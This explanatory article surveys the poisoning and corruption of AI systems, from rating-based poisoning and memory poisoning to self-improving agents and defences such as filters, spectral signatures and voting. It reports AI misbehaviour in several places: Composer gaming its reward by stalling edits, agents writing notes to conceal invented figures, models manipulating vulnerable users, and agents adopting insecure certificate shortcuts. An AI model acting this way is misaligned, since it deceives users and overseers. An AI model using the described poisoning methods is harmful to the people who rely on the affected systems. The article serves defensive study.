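Suppose a successful edit scores +1 and a failed one −1. On a hard task with a 30% chance of success, an attempt scores an average of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. A broken call never enters the training data, so it effectively scores 0, which is better than −0.4. Discarding faulty records, which may look like ordinary data cleaning, removed exactly the examples that should have counted against the model. The engineers fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. Their post does not explain how they discovered the problem.

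In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply that only asked a question carried no risk. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. The individual questions looked reasonable, since a good assistant does ask when a request is unclear. The engineers noticed because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code and saw the rate falling. They changed the reward function to stop the decline.

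Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely to happen but also more likely to be caught, since real users want to finish their work and will complain. They write that a higher score means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition failed in both of their examples, and the engineers had to repair the reward by hand. Fast updates shorten the wait for a repair, but they also leave less time to notice a problem before the next version builds on it. OpenAI began its full rollback about four days after it began the release. In that time, a model on Cursor's fastest schedule could go through 19 versions.

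Users may also react less often as agents take on longer jobs. They now usually respond within an hour when Composer suggests an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often, but with a complete result that is easier to judge.

### What did Tay learn?

The best-known case of users deliberately corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. Tay was supposed to imitate a young American woman and pick up language from the people it talked to. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or antisemitic, and Microsoft took it offline. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the company's apology.

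According to CNN (2016), Microsoft's chatbot Tay would repeat anything a user told it to if they began with "repeat after me". Many of its worst tweets came about this way. A system can echo a sentence without learning anything from it, so these tweets don't clearly show that Tay learned racism from the internet in a day, as people often say. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in this function or whether it emerged from training.

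Other offensive replies did not simply repeat a user's words. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay might have taken this from earlier conversations that day, from the text Microsoft used to build it, or from the wording of the question. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability and admitted a "critical oversight", but did not explain what the oversight was. Without Tay's logs and training records, outsiders cannot tell how much of its behaviour came from learning.

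In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond doubted that "learning" was the right word for what Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. He said it recorded users' text, cut it up and reassembled it. He listed some obvious fixes, such as not letting the system learn from a single user and keeping newly learned material out of public posts. But he thought Tay's real weakness was that it could not recognise when people were playing with it.

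Microsoft had reason to expect better, because its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. But Xiaoice's users were mostly friendly, so that experience gave Microsoft little indication of what hostile users would do.

### False facts planted through ratings

Most chatbots today do not change their weights during a conversation, so an attacker has to influence a later update. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could do this. Such a user can ask questions and rate the answers but cannot write the answers or edit the training data directly. The researchers simulated a user who prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then rates those answers highly.

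The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 200 (10%) were poisoned, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. One set of false facts described animals that do not exist. For comparison, they also gave the attacker privileged access to add false answers directly to the training data.

| Test | Before poisoning | Privileged access | Ratings alone |
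|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the false fact from two options | 5% | 97% | 51% to 65%, depending on the method |
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 63.2% | 62.9% | About 60% |

A developer who looked only at the general test would have seen little or no sign of the attack. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so at the lower end of the range for ratings alone, the model had lost its preference for the truth without gaining a clear preference for the falsehood.

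When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the animal was, poisoning through ratings had almost no effect at this dose. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time, against 93% with privileged access in the original experiment. The training method also mattered. The main experiments used one that learns from separate up and down votes. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the paper reports effects of only 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

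Training the model to write insecure code was easier. After 200 poisoned examples, it wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so training only had to make the unsafe one more likely, whereas an invented animal contradicts what it had learned. If so, ratings can corrupt a model's choice between familiar options more easily than its factual knowledge.

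### Would this work on a commercial chatbot?

Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial product, and they note that companies may have safeguards they could not evaluate. The most obvious difference between their study and a commercial system is scale. In one experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones were enough to make the model choose a false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share, as with the 250 documents in pretraining, but the study did not test anything close to the millions of ratings a large company may have. It also trained the model directly on the votes. Meta's method puts a reward model between the votes and the main model, and that reward model might learn that users like a cheerful tone without learning anything about one imaginary animal.

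Small products are more exposed because they collect fewer ratings. The 372 programmers at Google gave about 200 ratings in nine weeks, as many as there were poisoned examples in the main MIT experiment. If a company trained on so few ratings, one determined user could supply half of them. Limiting the number of ratings per account would prevent this, but it would not stop a group with many accounts, like the spammers who reported junk to Gmail as "not spam".

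A filter could look for many similar requests where the feedback rewards the same unusual claim. It should be better at detecting feedback that promotes an invented animal than feedback that promotes a slightly unsafe way of writing code, which may look like an ordinary preference. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a filter. Meta's safety classifier removed little of the bias against refusals, which is not encouraging, but that classifier had a different purpose.

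Developers often rely on pooling ratings from many users for protection, because it makes each person's rating count for less. But Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found using simulated users that even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Pooling doesn't prevent this, because the model still sees each conversation and can respond differently to different people. If 98 users in 100 receive good answers, the average rating will hardly reveal what happens to the other two.

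## What goes wrong when an agent changes its own memory, tools or instructions?

An agent that saves notes or tools can change from one task to the next while its weights stay fixed, whereas user ratings change a chatbot only when its developer trains a new version on them. Some agents also attempt a set of test tasks, review the record of their failures, and rewrite their own instructions or code to score higher.

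Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide such an agent into four parts: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps it uses to handle a task. If $A_i$ is the whole agent at task $i$, then

$$A_{i+1} = f(A_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the record of what the agent did, $r_i$ the feedback it received and $f$ the rule for updating it. Only a change to the model involves new weights.

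A stored note acts like a training example because it carries information, true or false, from past cases into later decisions. But a single note can change what an agent does, while the gibberish backdoor in pretraining took about 250 documents. A note usually affects only the people whose agents read it, whereas new weights reach every user of the model. Deleting a note is simpler than retraining, but someone must also find any later notes based on it.

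### Agents that became less safe without an attacker

Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. In one experiment, a coding agent did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarised its successful strategies. In another, a program called AFlow tried 20 changes to an agent's workflow and kept the version that scored best on coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code.

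| | Before | After self-improvement | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the new workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three solutions and a final step chose among them. In the case that Shao and colleagues analysed, this step selected the most detailed solution, which was also the most harmful. The cause of the memory agent's drop is less clear, because the researchers compared it with an agent that had no memory. Part of the drop could come from having a long list of strategies in the prompt, regardless of their content.

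One short reminder was for the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. The other, given at the final step of the workflow, was to consider safety. Both helped, but neither restored the original behaviour.

Memory can also fail abruptly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Meta's chatbot picked up a similar habit with its goodbyes, but only after training on a million examples.

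To test this more widely, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one, the memory favoured reassurance, and the agent advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. With these memories, seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without memory. A reminder reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figures show how easily misleading experience can sway an agent, but not how often real agents accumulate it.

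Tools caused problems when agents reused them in a new setting. An agent might write a program to unpack a harmless file, then use it on a file from a stranger without adding any checks. Across eight models, 65.5% of these second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate test, the agents had to decide whether to adopt public software that the researchers had added malicious code to. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69.0% of the time when prompted to assess safety first.

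The last route, training on self-generated tasks, does change the weights. Safety declined gradually during this training, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

OpenAI has found a related problem in its own training runs. When a long task fills an agent's context, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI published in September 2026. One agent that could not find the historical figures it needed for a financial model proposed in its summary to make up reasonable values and not mention this unless the user asked. OpenAI's monitoring flagged instructions to conceal problems in 2.15% of summaries from the training of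 GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. The agents often followed these instructions. The rates come from training, where concealing a failure may have earned a higher reward, and do not measure how often agents conceal problems in ordinary use.

### Poisoned test tasks

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, could secretly insert a backdoor into every new version of itself, even one built from clean source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to coding agents that rewrite themselves. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the test tasks but has no access to the agent or its model.

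The main set of tasks favoured the insecure habit of turning off certificate verification, which checks that a program has reached the genuine website and not an impostor. After several rounds of self-improvement, each agent attempted ten neutral tasks, three times each, where the check should have stayed on.

Two agents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, turned off certificate checks in all 30 solutions in every poisoned run. Roesner and Kohno had not changed how either agent improved itself, although they had fixed a fault in Hyperagents that exposed the test answers. Both agents had added an instruction about certificates to their own prompts. Some of these instructions limited the shortcut of skipping checks to special cases, but the models applied it everywhere. Neither agent produced any insecure solutions after improving itself on a clean version of the tasks.

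The third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves itself partly by writing tools. Its standard prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. The researchers therefore changed the prompt to encourage reusable code. The altered agent produced insecure code in all 30 solutions in both runs with the model Qwen3.5-397B, but produced none with two other models. This result does not show that an outsider could compromise the original agent.

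Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, resisted the attack in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but not in SICA or Hyperagents. The model alone is therefore not enough to stop the attack, and the design of the surrounding program seems to matter a great deal. The experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the program, because the researchers did not test every model in every agent.

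The attack also worked, though less consistently, for a second weakness, skipping the check of a digital signature. The three agents skipped it in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 neutral solutions. Attempts to plant a hidden backdoor mostly failed because the models treated it as a peculiarity of the test tasks. Every task in a poisoned set encouraged the same mistake, and Roesner and Kohno do not know whether a few such tasks would have any effect in a large, otherwise ordinary set.

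### Why later improvement on clean tasks did not help

The researchers let one contaminated agent of each type keep improving itself on new tasks. The table shows how many of 30 neutral solutions were still insecure afterwards.

| New tasks | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the original tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests, plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
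| Tasks written to penalise this particular mistake | 8 | 0 | 0 |

These agents keep changes that raise their scores. On a clean task, a program that skips the certificate check still fetches the right page, so it scores as well as a secure one and the agents have no reason to remove the bad instruction. The general security tests penalised the mistake only weakly. The wording of the certificate task did not always lead the agents to skip the check, so they passed it about half the time by chance.

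Only the third set of tasks had much effect, and writing those tasks required knowing what the poison was. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA kept a narrower version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a safe tool but still sometimes used the old one.

Automatic review did not reliably stop the contamination either. In SICA, a committee of three language models reviews every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three supported turning off the check because doing so raised the score. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording and the instruction remained. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it approved the first insecure change on the grounds that the tests required it, then blocked the next one.

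They suggest that designers add trusted tests, so that an agent cannot improve its total score by becoming less secure. A security veto should also apply regardless of the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's request for general improvements was a useful protection, although apparently nobody had written it for that purpose. Ordinary code-scanning software would have caught the crude mistakes in these experiments, but might miss subtler ones.

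### False notes from outsiders

An attacker can also try memory poisoning, which means getting a false note into an agent's memory, for example through an email or web page that the agent reads. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead an AI system during one session and usually lose their effect when the session ends. A poisoned note can influence the agent weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

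*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways agents come to store such notes. The agent may obey a direct request to remember something, decide that some information is worth keeping, include it in a summary of a long session, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases, using the same language model for both.

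OpenClaw stored the poisoned content in 34% of cases on average, and Hermes in 67%. A stored note then influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. The overall success rate was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. OpenClaw has to search for its saved memory, while Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session. These features help an agent use past experience, but they also made Hermes easier to poison.

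Other tests have found higher rates. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted the answers of ten agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. But such figures depend heavily on the test conditions. An earlier study reported success rates above 95% for getting false records into memory, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the study mostly used idealised conditions.

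### How common is memory poisoning?

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of email traffic for links to AI assistants and found 50 different prompts written to plant a promotional memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Typically, a website's "Summarize with AI" button opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

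All the senders were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and some had used freely available software made for this purpose. Microsoft counted attempts, but not how many of them altered an assistant's memory or recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

Security researchers have also shown that planted memories could make ChatGPT and Gemini leak personal data. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these demonstrations were proofs of concept that companies soon patched. Attempts to plant promotional memories are common enough to turn up in ordinary email, but their success rate is unknown. The evidence for data theft comes mainly from researchers.

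### Which protections work?

*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that an operator can intervene when an agent writes a note, retrieves it, or is about to act on it. Screening a note's text before storage is the least reliable of these options, because a false note can look ordinary. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters, and the best one caught 84% of the more conspicuous attacks but only 42.5% of those that resembled normal information. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that detected 83% of prompt injections rejected none of 360 poisoned memories.

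A note's source is harder to fake than a confident tone. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a trust score that uses both:

$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{trust in the content})$$

If an unknown sender has a score of 0.2, a note based on that sender's email cannot score higher, however convincing it sounds. The same limit must apply to any summary the agent writes from the note, or the rewriting will hide where the information came from. Knowing the source helps only if the system uses that knowledge well. In one test in *Utility Under Attack*, merely ranking notes from untrusted sources lower worked no better than having no defence.

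Das and colleagues compared four protections for an email assistant. Without protection, a planted note could still make the assistant send private data to the attacker after 100 harmless sessions. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable archive of past conversations. Usefulness is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Protection | Attack success | Usefulness | Does any kind of task fail completely? |
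|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | No |
| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No |
| Store only what the user writes | 5% | 89% | No |
| Store nothing more in a session after reading untrusted material | 5% | 71% | Yes |
| Block sending in any session that has used untrusted material | 0% | 71% | Yes |

The last rule is the most secure because it does not depend on recognising the attack. But it stops the assistant from reading an email and replying to it, which is much of what people want an email assistant to do.

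Asking the user to confirm doubtful information is less restrictive. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this with six recent models in a simulated office, where the agent paid suppliers and sent reports over 60 sessions. With no protection, between 2% and 93% of planted notes led to a wrong action, depending on the model. When the models could see a label marking each note as trusted or untrusted, the rate fell to 0–1% for four of them, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the software around the model also refused to act on untrusted notes without the user's approval, no attack succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 4.7% still succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

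The defence had a modest effect on normal use. With no attacker present, the agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% before. The user had to confirm or supply 15 genuine outside facts once each, which affected 15 of 105 requests. If the same facts had served 1,000 requests, the share would have been 1.5%. These results assume that the user always knows the right answer, and the planted notes were simple and did not adapt to the defence.

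Motwani also made untrusted notes expire after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted note can stay in memory, but it also deletes useful facts. Trusted and untrusted notes must stay separate when the agent tidies its memory. Where the system merged them, the user's own answers became untrusted and expired, so cautious models asked the same questions again.

Recording the sources of notes also makes the damage easier to repair. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted note, all the notes based on those documents disappeared if the system had recorded their sources. Without such records, 67% to 93% of the stored notes remained. Motwani did not measure how many genuine notes the clean-up also removed.

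Giving each user a separate memory keeps a false note from spreading to others, but does not protect the person who received the poisoned email. Dash and colleagues left shared memories out of their study, so their results do not show how much separation helps. Microsoft's Copilot and most other major assistants also let users view and delete saved memories, but this helps only if the memories form a readable list. Das and colleagues note that an attack on a searchable archive may leave nothing for the user to inspect.

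## How can corrupted data be found, or its effect limited?

Developers can defend against poisoning by removing suspicious examples before training, limiting their influence during training, or finding and repairing damage in the finished model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this classification in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Some of these methods also help with biased or synthetic data, but most assume that the bad examples are few or differ from the rest, which isn't true when a bias runs through a whole dataset. They also cannot supply missing records, so a lender or police force still needs to correct for selective observation.

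### Duplicates, outliers and quality filters

To find near-copies, software can break each text into short runs of words and compare the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two messages share 80 of the 100 different runs they contain between them, their similarity is 0.8, and a developer might keep only one. In the spam example, 60 junk messages cut the score of "lottery" from 0.95 to 0.41. If they were all copies of one message, removing duplicates would leave a single copy and a score of about 0.93. However, spammers can vary their wording to avoid detection. Removing duplicates also discards honest information, because 200 users who report the same message now count as one.

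Outlier filters remove examples that lie far from the rest. One type compares how often each word occurs in the new data and in a trusted collection. A developer can also have a language model read every example and judge whether it looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* tested both methods on a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, and each found all the poisoned examples. The word filter removed no other examples, while the language model also removed 6% of those without the trigger. On a clean dataset, the word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the language model flagged 7.8%.

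When poison is rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the real detections. Suppose 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned. A judge that flags all 250 and 7.8% of the clean examples will remove about 7,800 clean ones, so only about 3% of what it removes is poisoned. People could review the flagged examples, but they may not recognise the poison either. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of poisoned computer code in which people picked out only 4.45% of the poisoned examples.

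Poisoned data can also look ordinary. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including some that were given a full description of the attack.

### Detecting synthetic text

Most people who publish machine-written text are not trying to corrupt a model, so a detector can look for its usual statistical traces. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection of text in this way. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how sharply the frequency of rare word sequences falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Models tend to disagree less about machine-written text. The score is the distance from ordinary human text:

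$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here $f$ is the list of measurements, $\mu$ is their average in text known to be written by humans, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together in that text. With a single measurement, $s$ would be the number of standard deviations from the average. Including $\Sigma$ keeps overlapping measurements from counting twice.

The researchers tested the score on documents from four language models with at most 135 million parameters. It ranked a random machine-written document above a random human-written one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and text from a leading model would probably be harder to detect. The method is also slow, because the three scoring models need at least 3,600 hours per billion tokens on one processor core. Using them only for borderline cases cut the computation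 by about 62%.

After finding synthetic text, developers must still decide how much to delete, and deleting too much can remove useful documents. In a small experiment, Myakala and colleagues trained a model on 37 batches of text that included eight made-up facts. The model learned the facts well despite the synthetic text, so the filter had no damage to repair. When they removed the 75% of batches that the filter scored highest, they lost two of the documents containing the facts in one version and three in the other.

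### What filters remove by mistake

Legal contracts and clinical notes are repetitive even when people write them. Myakala and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged 5% of human text, but it flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic examples. When they set a threshold for each kind of text, using a separate sample of that kind, the rate fell to 4.4%. The examples came from templates, so the rates for real documents may differ.

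Filtering can similarly make a dialect rarer in training data. A developer who cleans the data with a toxicity model like those Sap and colleagues studied is likely to remove harmless text by African American writers more often than harmless text by other people. Suppose a dialect makes up 2% of a collection, and a filter removes 20% of the text in that dialect but only 10% of the rest. The dialect's share falls to about 1.8%, a change that is easy to overlook. If each new model learns only from the previous model's filtered output, the share falls to about 0.6% after ten rounds, even if the models copy their data perfectly.

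Outlier filters are especially likely to remove rare cases by mistake, since the record of a patient with an unusual disease may look much like a corrupted one. Developers can compare removal rates across dialects, subjects and groups, and have people who know the material review a sample of what the filter removed. They can then set separate thresholds for different groups, as Myakala and colleagues did. However, a higher threshold for one group also makes an attack easier, because poisoned data written in that group's style is more likely to pass the filter.

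### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that look normal to a filter may stand out inside a trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to clean a dataset of images:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label, such as "cat", and record the network's internal representation of each one, a list of numbers from one of its later layers.
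3. Subtract the average of these lists, which leaves each image's deviation from a typical "cat".
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the deviations vary most.
5. Give each image a score based on how far it lies along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat this for every label, and train a new network from scratch.

If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of image $i$ and $\bar R$ the average, the score is

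$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method works because the network uses the trigger to decide that a picture of a car is a "cat". Training therefore strengthens the trigger's signal in the representation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the images with this label, and $\Delta$ the difference between the average poisoned and the average clean representation. The poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. When this is large enough compared with the natural variance, $v$ points roughly along that line and the poisoned images get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups can be separated reliably if

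$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the averages must be about 11 times $\sigma$ apart. At 0.1%, they must be about 77 times $\sigma$ apart. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find this way.

The experiments used a standard collection with 5,000 images for each label. In one test, 500 poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked 92% of the time. The method removed all 500, and the backdoor never worked on the retrained network. In another test, the method left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. So a defender may not have to find every poisoned example.

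The defender has to guess how many examples are poisoned. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times the assumed number, so a correct guess of 250 poisoned images would mean losing at least 125 clean ones. Le and colleagues tested this method on models that summarise computer code, where the usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, the attack still worked every time after a defence with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. To find those settings, the researchers retrained models and measured the attack's success. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this, so the researchers propose an indirect measure that takes less work. Their settings also removed 10% or 15% of the data, so when only 1% was poisoned, at least nine-tenths of the discarded examples were clean.

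### Training that limits the influence of bad examples

Robust training limits the influence of extreme examples on a model, much as the median did in the averaging example. It can cap how much one example changes the weights, or leave out the examples with the highest loss.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Once the model has learned the general pattern, these 20 will usually be among the examples it predicts worst. If training leaves out the worst 3%, it drops them along with ten difficult but correct examples. But if another 2% of the data come from a small group that the model has not yet learned to handle, it will predict those examples badly too. Training may then leave them out in every round, so the model never learns them.

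This approach works poorly against backdoors. Tran and colleagues tried several robust training methods, and none could reliably detect the poisoned images. This is probably because a trigger is easy to learn, so the poisoned examples soon have a low loss.

Mathematical guarantees for robust training are also limited. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, point out that many of them depend on assumptions about the data and concern average accuracy. A model can therefore meet such a guarantee and still make the specific error an attacker wanted.

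### A guarantee from voting

Levine and Feizi developed a method that gives a guarantee for each individual answer. Suppose a developer divides the training data into 1,000 parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A hash function, a fixed rule that calculates a number from an example's content, decides which part the example joins. If an attacker adds one example, it enters one part, and the other 999 models stay exactly as they were. (The training procedure must give the same model whenever it receives the same data.)

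Suppose 620 models label a picture "cat", 300 say "dog", and 80 give other answers. In the worst case, one poisoned example switches one model from "cat" to "dog". The lead then shrinks by two votes, from 320 to 318. After $m$ poisoned examples it is still at least $320 - 2m$, so 159 of them cannot change the answer. With 160, the vote could be tied at 460 each, and "cat" still wins if the tie-breaking rule favours it. In general, the answer is safe against

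$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers and $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the leader and 1 if it does not. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the new version may join a different part. The guarantee for "cat" therefore covers only about 80 altered examples.

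The guarantee holds even if the developer doesn't know whether the data are clean. If the data already contain 100 poisoned examples, the models would have given the same answer without them. But "cat" could still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't protect against a bias that affects every part of the data.

### What voting costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which matters little on an easy task. When Levine and Feizi divided 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits among 1,200 models, the vote was right 95.9% of the time, and at least half of the test pictures had a correct answer that 448 added or removed examples could not change. On a harder set of 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the vote of 50 models was right 70.2% of the time, and the same guarantee held for only nine added or removed examples. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee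 to five examples, because the models agreed less often.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the drawbacks of these defenses on 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. They made the individual models smaller as the number of models grew.

| Models voting | Accuracy | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Backdoor success with 32 poisoned images |
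|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds | 70% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds | 54% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 47 seconds | 47% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds | 23% |

Training became faster, but the loss of accuracy would be unacceptable for most uses. The last column shows that voting can help even when there are more poisoned images than its guarantee covers, which is at most eight with 16 models. Each model received about two of the 32 poisoned images on average, often too few to learn the backdoor. With 1,281 poisoned images, the same attack succeeded about 99% of the time with or without voting.

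A second vote can strengthen the guarantee. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), all the models vote again, but only between the two leading answers. If 50 of the 80 models that had given other answers now vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog", the lead of "cat" grows from 320 votes to 340.

Wang and Feizi describe a variant that suits self-learning systems, in which each model is trained on data from a different period. If a company keeps 20 spam filters, each trained on one week's mail, and they vote 14 to 6 to block a message, an attack that lasted three weeks can change at most three votes. The message would still be blocked by 11 votes to 9. But the older filters may fail to recognise new kinds of spam, so this protection makes the system slower to adapt.

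### Why voting is harder for language models

A classifier chooses from a short list, while 20 language models may each word a correct answer differently. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the original guarantee assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same. If poisoned data changes an early token, every later token may change too.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the guarantee to generated text. In one version, all the models vote on a token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. The guarantee for a passage is the lowest guarantee among its tokens. Ghitu and Wicker also calculated how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the models generate a particular harmful phrase. This figure is often more useful, because many changes of wording are harmless.

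Researchers fine-tuned 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, each on 100 examples of requests and the software tools needed to carry them out. A vote among the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system choose another tool. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the copies in parallel on more processors could shorten the wait, but the total computation would stay the same.

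The guarantees for longer text were much weaker. With a run-off vote among 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, only about the first eight tokens on average were certain to stay the same after one change to the data, and only about one token after nine changes. Voting did better against an actual attack that altered 10% of the preference data. The attack's success rate fell from as much as 48.9% for a single model to less than 6% in every test.

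These guarantees cover only fine-tuning. All 500 copies came from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. To protect pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain many models separately, each on a fraction of the text, and run all of them for every answer. But even a few models might help. If the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were divided among ten models, each model would be trained on about 25, well below the number needed to create the backdoor.

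### Auditing the finished model

An audit can test a model's behaviour or examine its weights. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider both approaches significantly underdeveloped. They expect a general political slant to be easier to find than a backdoor, because a slant shows up in ordinary answers.

If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of ordinary prompts, the chance that $n$ random tests reveal it at least once is

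$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Running 3,000 tests gives a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. A backdoor with a rare trigger has almost no chance of appearing in any one test, so more tests of the same kind help little. Audits of models poisoned in *Phantom Transfer* succeeded only sometimes. Direct questions raised suspicion in every test of a poisoned model that needed no trigger, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. They worked much less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

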